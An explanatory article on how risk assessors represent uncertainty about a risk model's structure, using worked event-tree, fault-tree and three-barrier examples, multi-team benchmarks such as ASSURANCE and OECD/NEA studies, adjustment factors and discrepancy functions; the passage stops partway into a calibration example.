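# Uncertainty about model structure in risk assessment, and how to represent it

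## Risk models and the three kinds of uncertainty in them

Risk assessment means working out in advance how an activity could cause harm, how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Where harm is frequent, as on the roads, assessors can mostly count past cases. Severe accidents at nuclear plants are too rare for that, so assessors build a risk model, a formal account of how a hazard leads to harm, and compute probabilities and losses from it. Every risk model has a structure, made up of events, causes, connections and pathways, and a set of numbers that the assessor puts into that structure. The assessor may be wrong about either. There is a standard technique for expressing uncertainty about the numbers. Engineers, statisticians, seismologists and climate scientists have developed several techniques for expressing uncertainty about the structure, which also arises in estimates of the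 risks from AI.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. The answer to all three is a list. Each line holds a scenario s, its probability p and a measure x of the damage, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

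R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A scenario is one way harm can come about, and its pathway is the chain of steps within it. In practice each line stands for a category, so "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes. The categories must not overlap, or the analyst counts the same event twice. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, an online textbook, still starts from the same triplet.

In an invented example, a plant pumps a toxic liquid from tankers into a storage tank. About once in ten years, a transfer goes wrong and the tank starts to overfill. Three barriers are meant to prevent a large release. An automatic shut-off should stop the flow. If it fails, an operator who hears the alarm should stop the pump, and if the operator fails too, a walled basin around the tank should hold the liquid. The shut-off fails in 2 of 100 cases, the operator in 10 of 100 and the basin in 5 of 100.

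An event tree is a diagram that starts at one initiating event, here the overfill, and forks at each barrier into a branch for success and a branch for failure. To find how often a path occurs, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of every branch along the path. Each branch probability is conditional on the branches before it.

| Path through the tree | Frequency per year | Liquid that escapes |
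|---|---|---|
| Shut-off works | 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 | none |
| Shut-off fails, operator stops the pump | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.0018 | 1 tonne |
| Shut-off and operator fail, basin holds | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.00019 | 10 tonnes |
| All three barriers fail | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00001 | 200 tonnes |

Each row of the table is one triplet. Many people define risk as probability times consequence, but Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because it can give almost the same figure for a small spill and a disaster. In the last three rows, the products are 0.0018, 0.0019 and 0.0020 tonnes a year. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to add the frequencies from the bottom of the table upwards and plot the result as a "risk curve". At this plant, a release of 1 tonne or more happens once in 500 years, one of 10 tonnes or more once in 5,000 years, and one of 200 tonnes once in 100,000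 years.

### Where the branch probabilities come from

The figure of 0.02 for the shut-off needs an explanation of its own, and a fault tree supplies it. The analyst starts from a failure and works backwards to the faults that could produce it, until each remaining fault is a "basic event" such as a stuck valve. Gates join the faults. Under an AND gate the failure above occurs only if all the faults below it occur; under an OR gate any one of them is enough. For two faults A and B that are independent of each other:

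AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

OR: P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

The plant's shut-off has one level sensor and two valves in the same pipe, so closing either valve stops the flow. The shut-off fails if the sensor fails OR if valve 1 AND valve 2 both stick. If the failure probability is 0.01 for the sensor and 0.1 for each valve, the AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the pair of valves, and the OR gate gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199, or about 0.02, for the whole shut-off.

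If the two valves are not independent, the AND formula becomes P(A) × P(B | A), where the bar means "given", and the analyst needs to know how much more likely one failure makes the other. A convenient way to handle such links is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable, each arrow is a direct influence, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every state of the nodes that point to it. Suppose that maintenance is poor with probability 0.1, and that a valve sticks with probability 0.55 under poor maintenance and 0.05 otherwise. Each valve still fails one time in ten overall, but both fail together with probability 0.0325, over three times the 0.01 they would have if independent. The analyst can also reason backwards through the network. An inspector who finds one valve stuck should raise the probability of poor maintenance from 0.1 to 0.55, and the probability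 that the other valve is stuck from 0.1 to 0.325. In the basic version of the plant, the valves stay independent.

### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

"The valve fails with probability 0.1" can describe either how often such valves fail in a long run of trials or how confident somebody is that this valve will fail. Kaplan and Garrick called the long-run share a frequency and kept the word "probability" for the degree of confidence. To give confidence a scale, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower, and it means the same degree of confidence when applied to a horse race.

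They then combined the two ideas. A person asked what share of 10,000 coin tosses will come up heads can answer with a curve that spreads probability over the possible shares. An assessor can do the same for the possible long-run failure frequencies of a valve. Once every scenario's frequency has such a curve, the single risk curve becomes a family of curves, and the assessor can say, for example, "we are 90 per cent confident that releases of 10 tonnes or more are no more frequent than this".

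Later writers call chance variation aleatory uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out the usual reading of these terms for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's name for the kind of analysis described here. On the usual reading, a risk model describes aleatory uncertainty, since it treats initiating events and component failures as random, while epistemic uncertainty concerns how well the model represents the plant. Whether the valve sticks on the next overfill is a matter of chance, but more testing could settle whether its long-run failure rate is 0.1 or 0.05.

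Not everyone accepts that the difference between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is real. Flage, Aven and colleagues, in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, quote the risk analyst George Apostolakis as saying that all uncertainty stems from lack of knowledge and that the distinction is only for convenience. They also cite Robert Winkler, who thought the distinction flawed in principle but useful in practice. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, report that some ecologists classify randomness itself as epistemic uncertainty, because a process may look random only to people who know too little about it. Assessors can use the distinction without settling the dispute, since it still identifies which uncertainty further evidence could change.

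### Parameters, structure and completeness

According to Bensi and colleagues, William Vesely and Dale Rasmuson further divided epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty in the 1980s. Nuclear assessors still use these categories.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a risk model whose structure the assessor takes as given. The valve's failure rate is an example. Valves of one type rarely fail, so there is little data for estimating the rate, and Drouin and colleagues add that maintenance records do not always show whether a fault would have stopped the component from performing its function.

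Structural uncertainty, which engineering texts call "model uncertainty", is uncertainty about which structure is right or good enough. Drouin and colleagues say it arises when analysts could represent some aspect of a plant in several ways and none is clearly more correct than the others. In their example, analysts do not know whether an accident calls for one working pump or two, which determines the gate at the top of the pumping system's fault tree. Similarly, an engineer at the storage plant may doubt whether one closed valve can hold against the full pressure of the pump. If both must close, one stuck valve defeats the shut-off, and the AND gate over the valves becomes an OR gate. The pair of valves then fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, and the shut-off with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.81, or about 0.2. This is ten times the earlier figure, although the failure probabilities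 of the sensor and of each valve are unchanged.

Completeness uncertainty concerns scenarios, causes or pathways that none of the available risk models contain. Some omissions are deliberate. A plant's assessors may have left out earthquakes, accidents during shutdown, or the effects of ageing and poor organisation because they lacked money or an agreed method. At the storage plant, an earthquake could break the filling controls and crack the basin in the same minute, but the event tree has no branch for this. Other omissions are unknown to everyone, so nobody can give an example. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category, with its own probability, to the list of scenarios. This is an early form of what modellers now call a leak term.

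Structural uncertainty is hard to distinguish from completeness uncertainty. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), the final report of the European ASSURANCE project, describes completeness uncertainty as "a special category of model uncertainty". The NRC's *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012) in effect does the same, but gives it a separate heading because nobody can quantify what a risk model leaves out.

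At that workshop, specialists from the regulator and the industry sorted 133 sources of uncertainty under four headings: the usual three and "level of detail". Their decisions on fire risk look uneven, because they spread four omissions across three of the headings. They put the missing treatment of a shutdown from outside the control room under model uncertainty. They put an incomplete list of the ways fire can set off several pieces of equipment at once under completeness, but an incomplete list of the accidents a fire can start under level of detail. They listed the choice of scenarios for damage to the main control board under both model uncertainty and level of detail.

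A workable test for telling structural uncertainty from incompleteness is whether the assessor can already specify the alternative model. The question of one valve or two is structural, because the assessor can draw both fault trees. The earthquake is a matter of completeness until somebody draws its branch; after that, whether to include the branch is a structural question. The line between structure and parameters is also blurred. Drouin and colleagues concede that changing a parameter value can amount to using a slightly different model. A fault tree with no shared cause of failure, for example, gives the same results as one whose shared cause has probability zero. Analysts keep the categories apart mainly because they treat them differently. They give parameters probability distributions, but for structure they usually choose one approach, often one their profession has agreed on, and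 check how much the results would change under another.

### Propagation

An assessor who doubts the numbers can replace each one with a probability distribution and compute the distribution of the result. This is called propagation, and the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* presents it as the way to obtain estimates of nuclear risk. The usual tool is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer randomly draws a value for every uncertain parameter, runs the risk model with those values, and repeats this many thousands of times. Only the parameter values change between runs, while the barriers, the gates and the order of events stay fixed. The results form a distribution for the outcome. For example, the four numbers behind the worst row of the table can serve as the medians of independent lognormal distributions, which are skewed curves for positive quantities,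 each with a 5 per cent chance of more than twice the median and a 5 per cent chance of less than half. The yearly frequency of a 200-tonne release then has a median of 1 in 100,000, a mean of about 1.4 in 100,000 and a 90 per cent range from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 25,000. This range extends a factor of 4 each way from the median. The factor would be 16 if all four numbers were high or low together, but when they are drawn independently, high and low values partly cancel.

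Sometimes the draws should not be independent. If the plant's two valves are the same make, the assessor estimates one failure rate from one set of records, and each run has to use the same draw for both valves. Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. With a median of 0.1 and the same spread as before, the mean probability that both valves stick is 0.0143 with a shared draw and 0.0119 with separate draws. The difference can matter to a regulator, because many of the NRC's acceptance guidelines apply to the mean.

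In symbols, let M be the structure of the risk model, θ its parameters and y the outcome. Propagation computes

p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

The first term under the integral is the distribution of the outcome for one set of parameter values, and the second is the assessor's distribution over those values. For the storage plant, y is the yearly frequency of a 200-tonne release, and M consists of the three-barrier event tree and the fault tree for the shut-off. Every term is conditional on M, including the one for the parameters. Bensi and colleagues note that parameter uncertainty is generally conditional on a specific model. For example, a failure rate for the operator has meaning only in a risk model that includes an operator.

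Flage and colleagues argue more broadly that any probability P(A) in a risk assessment is P(A | K), where K is the background knowledge of the people who assigned it. Two assessments can give the same probability, one based on ample data and well-tested models and the other mostly on strong assumptions, and a decision-maker who sees only the probability cannot tell them apart. Flage and colleagues therefore want assessors to report K alongside the probability. The model structure M is a part of K that an assessor can write down, compare with alternatives and change.

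## What propagating parameters leaves out

Propagation varies the numbers inside one structure, but the result can move further when the structure changes. For example, a plant might have three identical barriers between an initiating event and a release. The assessor does not know the exact probability that each barrier fails on demand, meaning when it is needed, and gives this probability a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.1 and a 90 per cent range from 0.05 to 0.2. The result, y, is the probability that the initiating event ends in a release.

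### Three structures for one plant

In structure A, the barriers fail independently of each other, and a release needs all three failures:

y = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

With each barrier at its median, y is 0.1³ = 0.001. With independent draws, 90 per cent of the results lie between about 0.0003 and 0.0033. If the same draw is used for all three barriers, as it was for the storage plant's two valves, the interval is wider, but its upper end is still only 0.2³ = 0.008.

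Structure B has the same barriers and a shared cause of failure. A tenth of each barrier's failures now come from an event that disables all three at once, such as the loss of a common power supply. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The shared event has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and each barrier fails on its own with probability 0.09:

y ≈ 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107

In structure C, the barriers are independent again, but there is a way round them. With probability 0.005, the initiating event finds a bypass, such as a temporary hose that a maintenance crew left connected, and the barriers make no difference:

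y ≈ 0.005 + 0.1³ = 0.006

The table gives the results when the shared cause and the bypass each have the same relative spread as a barrier and all draws are independent.

| Structure | y with every number at its median | 90 per cent interval | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: independent barriers | 0.001 | 0.0003 to 0.0033 | 0.0013 | 0.0011 |
| B: shared cause | 0.0107 | 0.006 to 0.021 | 0.0119 | 0.0049 |
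| C: bypass | 0.006 | 0.003 to 0.011 | 0.0068 | 0.0026 |

An assessor cannot tell structure A from structure B by testing barriers one at a time, because each barrier fails about one time in ten in both. Only tests or incidents that involve several barriers at once would help, and a plant may have few of those.

More sampling does not help either, because it only makes the estimate of what follows from structure A more precise. The standard error of the estimated mean of y is about 0.00003 with 1,000 runs and 0.000001 with a million. About 6 runs in 10,000 exceed 0.0107, however many are made, because the three barriers together happen to be very unreliable in those runs. No run includes a shared cause, because structure A contains no such event.

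An assessor could push A's interval up to 0.0107 by widening the distributions for the barriers, but each barrier's 95th percentile would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.39, which test data might well rule out. The wider interval would also be a poor guide to what to do. If the plant's owner added a fourth barrier of the same kind, y would fall tenfold under A, to 0.0001. Under B, it would fall only from 0.0107 to 0.0101 if the shared cause disabled the new barrier too. Under C, it would fall from 0.006 to 0.0051 if the bypass avoided the new barrier. The owner would do better to separate the power supplies or look for stray hoses, but structure A would not show this.

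### Variance within and between structures

Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1987), in *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, proposed research on carrying the uncertainty from the modelling step of an analysis through to its conclusions. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, then treated a model's structure and its parameters separately. With that separation, the variance of a prediction splits into two parts. Suppose that an assessor considers several structures and gives structure k the probability wₖ. If y has mean μₖ and variance σₖ² under structure k, then

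Var(y) = Σ wₖ σₖ² + Σ wₖ (μₖ − μ)², where μ = Σ wₖ μₖ

The first sum is the average variance within the structures, and the second is the variance between their means. Propagating parameter uncertainty gives only the first sum, and only if the assessor repeats it for every structure. An assessor who uses a single structure gets only that structure's variance, σₖ².

For the three-barrier plant, giving each structure a probability of one third keeps the arithmetic simple. The variance within structures is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the variance between them about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, so nearly two-thirds of the total variance is between structures. The variance under structure A alone is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, or 4 per cent of the total.

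The between-structure part of the variance can stay large even when the assessor strongly prefers one structure. If A has probability 0.9 and B and C have 0.05 each, the total variance is smaller, but the between-structure part still makes up about 70 per cent of it because the results from B and C lie so far from A's. The mean of y is then 0.0021, compared with 0.0013 under A alone.

The formula depends on the probabilities wₖ, which somebody has to justify. Draper's method averages over the structures, using data to weight them. The formula also covers only the structures on the list. If a release can happen by a pathway that A, B and C all lack, neither sum includes it.

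### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

For a real plant, nobody has the full list of possible model structures or their probabilities. However, several teams can each build their own risk model of the same plant, and their results can be compared. The spread between the results reflects differences in data and scope as well as model structure, so it does not measure structural uncertainty alone, but it does show how much a result can depend on who carried out the assessment.

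The ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001) did this with an ammonia storage plant. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a loading station for trucks. Seven European teams from consultancies, research institutes, a university and a regulator took part. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the teams studied the same documents, visited the site for two days and put further questions to the plant's staff. Each team then looked for hazards in its own way and calculated the risk with its own methods and data. To make the results comparable, the teams also analysed eleven agreed accident scenarios. Six teams calculated frequencies for these, and the seventh counted the barriers that would have to fail.

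Lauridsen and colleagues, who coordinated the project, found that the teams' estimates differed by factors of up to around 10,000. For the rupture of one 10-inch pipe, the lowest estimate was once in 50 million years and the highest once in 2,500 years. The coordinators then fixed some of the assumptions, such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries a year, and asked the teams to calculate again. The table gives frequencies per year for three of the accidents.

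| Accident | Range in the first round | Highest ÷ lowest | Range with shared assumptions | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| Truck and unloading arm come apart | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |
| Tank of a truck bursts | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |

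Much of the disagreement about the pipe arose because the teams were analysing different things. They assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres. The team with the lowest frequency assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed that it was always in use. The team with the highest frequency assumed the shortest length, but it also included external damage as a separate cause, which dominated its result. Once all the teams used 10 metres of pipe and 8,000 hours a year, their estimates were within a factor of 6 of each other.

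The same treatment hardly changed the spread for the truck's unloading arm. One team had divided the accident into four causes: a break in the arm, a truck that moves during unloading, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. It could find general failure data only for the break and had to guess the other three, which made up most of its total. Without that team's estimate, the highest would be 40 times the lowest. Lauridsen and colleagues call the team's figure exceptionally pessimistic. But this was also the team that considered causes for which no data existed, and the exercise could not show whether its guesses were too high or the other teams had left something out.

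Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that shared assumptions reduced the differences between estimates to one or two orders of magnitude for every accident except the truck's unloading arm. Their figures show two more exceptions. For the arm that unloads ships, the highest estimate was still about 600 times the lowest. For the bursting truck tank, the range grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold between the rounds.

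Other causes of disagreement included different sources of failure data, different numbers from the same source, and different decisions about whether to count valves and flanges as part of a pipe. Only some teams multiplied general failure rates by a factor for vibration and corrosion.

The teams also used different structural assumptions to calculate consequences. For a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the entire contents would escape at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one team assumed that 40 per cent of the roof would be gone. When ammonia spills from a ship's tank on to water, part of it dissolves and part evaporates. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8 to 60 per cent. In one set of weather conditions, their estimates of how far a lethal concentration would spread from that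 spill ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

Lauridsen and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the risk models from the effect of the data, but could not. They would have had to run every team's model on the same inputs, and the models' basic events only partly overlapped. So they used the term "operational" uncertainty for the effect of all the choices an analyst makes, including the choice of database, the boundaries of the study and the habits of the analyst's country.

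The six teams that calculated frequencies agreed much better on the order of the accidents. All six ranked a burst truck tank among the least likely, and four ranked an accident at the ship's unloading arm as the most likely. The team that counted barriers found four against an accident at the ship's arm and only one or two against a burst truck tank, so it ranked the arm among the least likely accidents and the tank among the most likely. A count of barriers leaves out how reliable they are and whether they can fail together. It would also rate structures A and B of the three-barrier plant the same, although a release is ten times as likely under B.

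A reliable ranking may be enough for an owner deciding which part of the plant to improve first, but not for a planning authority that has to draw a line on a map. In the Netherlands, the limit for housing near an existing plant was a risk of death of 1 in 100,000 a year for a person who was always at that location. One team put this line an average of 125 metres from the ammonia plant, and another put it at 1,310 metres. Teams can sometimes reach the same decision despite such differences. For an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, their estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch criterion allowed only 10, so every team found the risk too high. This result did not apply to the real site, because the coordinators had invented a dense population around the plant to bring out the differences between the teams.

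All these figures measure disagreement, and the true frequencies remain unknown. In *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008) distinguish between comparing methods with each other and comparing them with what actually happens. Researchers can test methods for predicting operators' mistakes in the second way, because they can watch control-room crews in a simulator. They have few breaks to observe for a pipe that may break once in 2,500 years or once in 50 million.

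### Other comparisons between teams

Before ASSURANCE, eleven teams analysed major chemical hazards in a European exercise between 1988 and 1990. Markert and colleagues report that the final results differed very widely, and that ASSURANCE was started because the organisers could not trace the sources of the differences in enough detail.

An earlier European benchmark, on the reliability of technical systems, is more directly relevant to propagation. Aniello Amendola described it in 1986, and Lauridsen and colleagues summarise its finding that individual teams' error ranges were significantly narrower than the range of point estimates across teams. A reader with only one team's report would therefore have been too confident. The variance formula predicts this pattern if each team propagated uncertainty within its own model structure, although differences in data could also produce it.

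The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has organised similar comparisons for models that predict how radioactive substances move through the environment. Linkov and Burmistrov (2003) drew lessons from them in *Model Uncertainty and Choices Made by Modelers*. They considered the methods for parameter uncertainty fairly well developed, but found that practical risk assessments still rarely dealt with model uncertainty and that running several alternative models was one of the few techniques available for doing so. *Radionuclides in fruit systems* describes one IAEA comparison, in which a working group ran several models of fruit contamination on the same two cases, a single deposit of radioactive material and a continuous one. According to the study, such comparisons are uncommon partly because each independent model takes considerable resources to develop and calibrate.

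### Benchmarks with common inputs

Later nuclear benchmarks came closer to isolating the effect of the models, because the organisers supplied more of the inputs. In 2023, the risk assessment working group of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency started one for "Level 3" assessments, which start with a release from a nuclear plant and calculate the harm to people outside. Six organisations, each with a different computer code, analysed the same fictional release from a 20-metre stack on flat land in twelve fixed kinds of weather.

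van Oudenaren, Grupa and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Level 3 Probabilistic Safety Assessment Codes*, published interim results. They divided the highest estimate of the concentration of radioactive material near the ground by the lowest. This ratio was as low as 1.6 in dry, turbulent weather and as high as 16 in rain and stable air, with an average of 5.4. The differences grew in the later steps of the calculation, and the estimates of long-term cancer risk were at times more than a factor of 100 apart.

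Even here, differences in structure are mixed with differences in parameter values. Some codes related dose to cancer risk with a straight line and others with a curve, which is a difference in structure. For deaths from radiation sickness, all the teams that reported results used the same type of formula with different parameter values.

Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, report that the user's interpretation of the task also had a significant influence in the completed exercise. Three rounds of calculation, with clarifications in between, reduced the differences between the teams. The full report was still awaiting publication in July 2026, so the published ratios come from an early round and the final ones may be smaller.

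The closest real counterpart to structures A and B is in another benchmark by the same working group, *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023). PSA (probabilistic safety assessment) is another name for PRA. The study compared six organisations' risk models of a digital protection system, the computers that shut down a reactor and start its emergency cooling. The organisers gave all six the same simplified plant and invented failure data. The protection system had four identical divisions, each with two subsystems, and either subsystem could trigger a shutdown.

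In the first comparison, the results differed so much that the participants could learn little else from them. They differed because each team had chosen for itself which components could fail together from a common cause. The participants therefore agreed to use the same groups of these components, and all six teams then estimated the probability that the shutdown signal fails at between 2.4 and 5.4 in 10,000.

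The amount of detail in the risk models made little difference to this result. The French utility EDF used 64 basic events and obtained 2.5 in 10,000, while the Korean institute KAERI used 2,664 and obtained 2.4 in 10,000. The two highest estimates came from teams whose software could not handle every combination of failures among 16 identical input modules. Those teams instead counted any shared failure of four or more modules as a failure of all 16, which made the modules' contribution to the risk about ten times as large as in the other teams' results.

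The participants could not settle whether a common cause could disable both subsystems at once and saw merit in both views, so each team calculated the result both ways. When they assumed the two subsystems were completely independent, the probability that the shutdown signal fails dropped to between 1.2 and 3.4 in 10 million, roughly a thousandth of the earlier figure. Each team changed only this assumption in its risk model, so the difference is due to the model's structure. However, the plant and its data were invented, and complete independence is an extreme case. The effect on the plant as a whole was also much smaller. In the accident the teams analysed, a loss of the main water supply to the steam system, the frequency of reactor core damage fell only from between 6.3 and 7.8 per 100,000 years of operation to about 5.1, because failures of pumps, valves and other mechanical equipment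 made up most of the remaining risk.

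## Adjustment factors: correcting a single reference model

Few assessments have the money for several independent risk models. An assessor with only one can still allow for structural uncertainty by attaching an uncertain correction to its output. The risk model then serves as the reference model. If its output is y*, the correction can take either of two forms:

y = y* × F  or  y = y* + E

An adjustment factor here is either F, which multiplies the reference model's output, or E, which is added to it. If the reference model is exactly right, F is 1 and E is 0. The assessor gives F or E a probability distribution, and makes it wide if the reference model could be badly wrong. The multiplicative form suits probabilities and frequencies, which cannot be negative and often range over several powers of ten. The additive form suits quantities such as temperatures.

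In the 1980s, Ali Mosleh and George Apostolakis studied how to treat an expert's estimate as evidence with its own error. The same reasoning applies to a model's estimate. In *Two methods for the structured assessment of model uncertainty by experts*, Zio and Apostolakis (1996) call this the adjustment-factor formulation and present it alongside the alternative of listing several plausible hypotheses.

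### A judged factor for the three barriers

For the plant with three barriers, structure A can serve as the reference model. It treats the barriers as independent and gives y* = 0.001. Suppose that the assessor has no record of past errors, thinks structure A is as likely to be too high as too low, and wants a correction just wide enough to reach the result for a shared cause, 0.0107. A lognormal F with a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 10.7 does this. The standard deviation of ln F is

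σ = ln 10.7 / 1.645 = 1.44

and the mean of F is exp(σ²/2), or 2.8. The mean of y therefore rises from 0.001 to 0.0028, and its 90 per cent interval runs from 0.00009 to 0.0107.

The upper end of this interval is reasonable, but the lower half of the distribution is hard to defend. Half the probability lies below 0.001, but none of the three structures gives a result that low when its numbers are at their medians. The shared cause and the bypass both make a release more likely. The assessor could choose a distribution for F that starts at 1, but would then need a reason to think structure A errs only on the low side. That reason would have to come from some idea of what structure A leaves out.

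### Learning a factor from past errors

When a model has a record of predictions, the assessor can compare them with what happened. López Droguett and Mosleh (2008), in *Bayesian Methodology for Model Uncertainty Using Model Performance Data*, use Bayes' rule to learn from such a record. The rule combines an initial distribution with new data and gives the data more influence as they accumulate.

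In a simple version, each past case supplies a ratio r of the observed value to the predicted one. The logarithms of these ratios scatter around an unknown average m with standard deviation s. Before seeing any data, the assessor expects m to be around 0, with standard deviation t. After n cases, the best estimate of m is

m̂ = [n t² / (n t² + s²)] × (average of ln r)

Suppose that five similar plants have had enough incidents to show how often all three barriers failed, and that the true figures were 2, 2, 4, 8 and 8 times what structure A predicted. The average of ln r is then ln 4, and s is ln 2. If the judged factor supplies the starting distribution, t is 1.44 and the fraction in brackets is 0.96. The median of F moves from 1 to 3.8. With only one plant, whose ratio was 4, the median would move to 3.1.

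The next plant will differ from the average, as the first five did, so the distribution of F has to include that scatter as well as the remaining uncertainty about m. The 90 per cent interval for y then runs from 0.0011 to 0.013, and only 4 per cent of the probability lies below 0.001. The assessor has learned the direction of the error from the five plants, which the judged factor did not specify.

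An assessor who propagates uncertainty in the barriers' failure probabilities and then multiplies by the learned factor counts that parameter uncertainty twice. The five ratios already reflect every error in the predictions, including wrong values for those probabilities. In this example, such errors could account for all the scatter between the plants, because propagating the uncertainty in the probabilities through structure A gives results with about the same spread.

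| Treatment of structure A | Median of y | 90 per cent interval | Mean | Probability that y is below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier probabilities propagated, no factor | 0.001 | 0.0003 to 0.0033 | 0.0013 | 50% |
| Judged factor only | 0.001 | 0.00009 to 0.0107 | 0.0028 | 50% |
| Learned factor only | 0.0038 | 0.0011 to 0.013 | 0.0050 | 4% |
| Learned factor and propagated probabilities | 0.0038 | 0.0007 to 0.021 | 0.0065 | 10% |

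To avoid this, the assessor has to allow for errors in the inputs while estimating the factor. *Bayesian Framework for Characterizing Geotechnical Model Uncertainty* does this for four methods of calculating whether a slope is stable. The data come from centrifuge tests, which spin a small slope to reproduce the stresses in a large one. The calculation can include uncertainty about the input parameters and the observations when it updates the statistics of each method's error.

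### Partial records and expert judgement

An assessor who really had five such plants could estimate the release probability from their records and would hardly need structure A. Usually, though, test data exist for some of the physical processes in an accident but not for the accident as a whole. *An Integrated Approach for Characterization of Uncertainty in Complex Best Estimate Safety* (Pourgol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh, 2013) describes how nuclear engineers handle this in the computer codes that simulate water and steam during a reactor accident. Such a code can use thousands of submodels and fitted formulas, and one established procedure corrects them with multipliers.

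Pourgol-Mohamad and colleagues propose two stages. The analyst first assigns uncertainties to the code's inputs and submodels and propagates them. In their example, they ran the code 93 times to get a range for the temperature of the metal around the fuel in LOFT, an experimental reactor, and compared that range with measurements from a LOFT test. The analyst then uses experiments on whole systems to update the distribution of the output. This update is meant to account, at least partly, for the user's choices, numerical approximations and sources of error that the first stage missed. A correction based on observed errors can also cover causes that nobody has identified, because the errors include their effects.

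But many of these experiments use scaled-down facilities, so someone has to decide how far the results apply to a full-size reactor. For such cases, Pourgol-Mohamad and colleagues conclude that any numerical treatment of model uncertainty will depend mainly on expert judgement. The problem is worse for stores of radioactive waste. Zio and Apostolakis turn to experts there because the models are so hard to validate over the distances and periods that the regulations cover.

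Judging a factor involves asking at least how well the model works on the problems it was made for and how well it applies to the problem in hand. *Bayesian Treatment of Model Uncertainty for Partially Applicable Models* (López Droguett and Mosleh, 2014) adds experts' beliefs about a model's quality to the data on its performance. According to *A hierarchical tree-based decision making approach for assessing the relative trustworthiness* (Bani-Mustafa, Pedroni and colleagues), this method distinguishes the two qualities as credibility and applicability. A well-tested model can have high credibility and low applicability. If the five plants in the example have a shared power supply and the new plant does not, the factor of 3.8 summarizes their errors well but is a poor correction for the new plant. Similarly, no single factor fits all models of smoke in building fires, because their errors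 vary with the type of fire.

### Discrepancy functions

If the error varies with the conditions, the correction can vary too. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, developed a method for this. Scientists often calibrate a computer model, which means adjusting its parameters until its output matches observations. Kennedy and O'Hagan also correct for the mismatch that remains at the best-fitting parameter values. They illustrated the method with data from a release of radioactive material at Tomsk in Russia and from a simulated nuclear accident. In symbols,

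z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where z is an observation made under conditions x, η is the computer model with parameters θ, and ε is measurement error. The discrepancy function δ is the gap between the computer model and reality. Its shape is unknown, so the analyst gives it a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which neighbouring points tend to have similar values.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) examined what such a function can achieve, using an example simple enough that the right answer is known. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) gives the details. A machine converts effort x into work. At low effort it produces 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, but friction and other losses reduce this rate as effort rises, so the true output is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). The computer model omits these losses and assumes that output is proportional to effort, βx.

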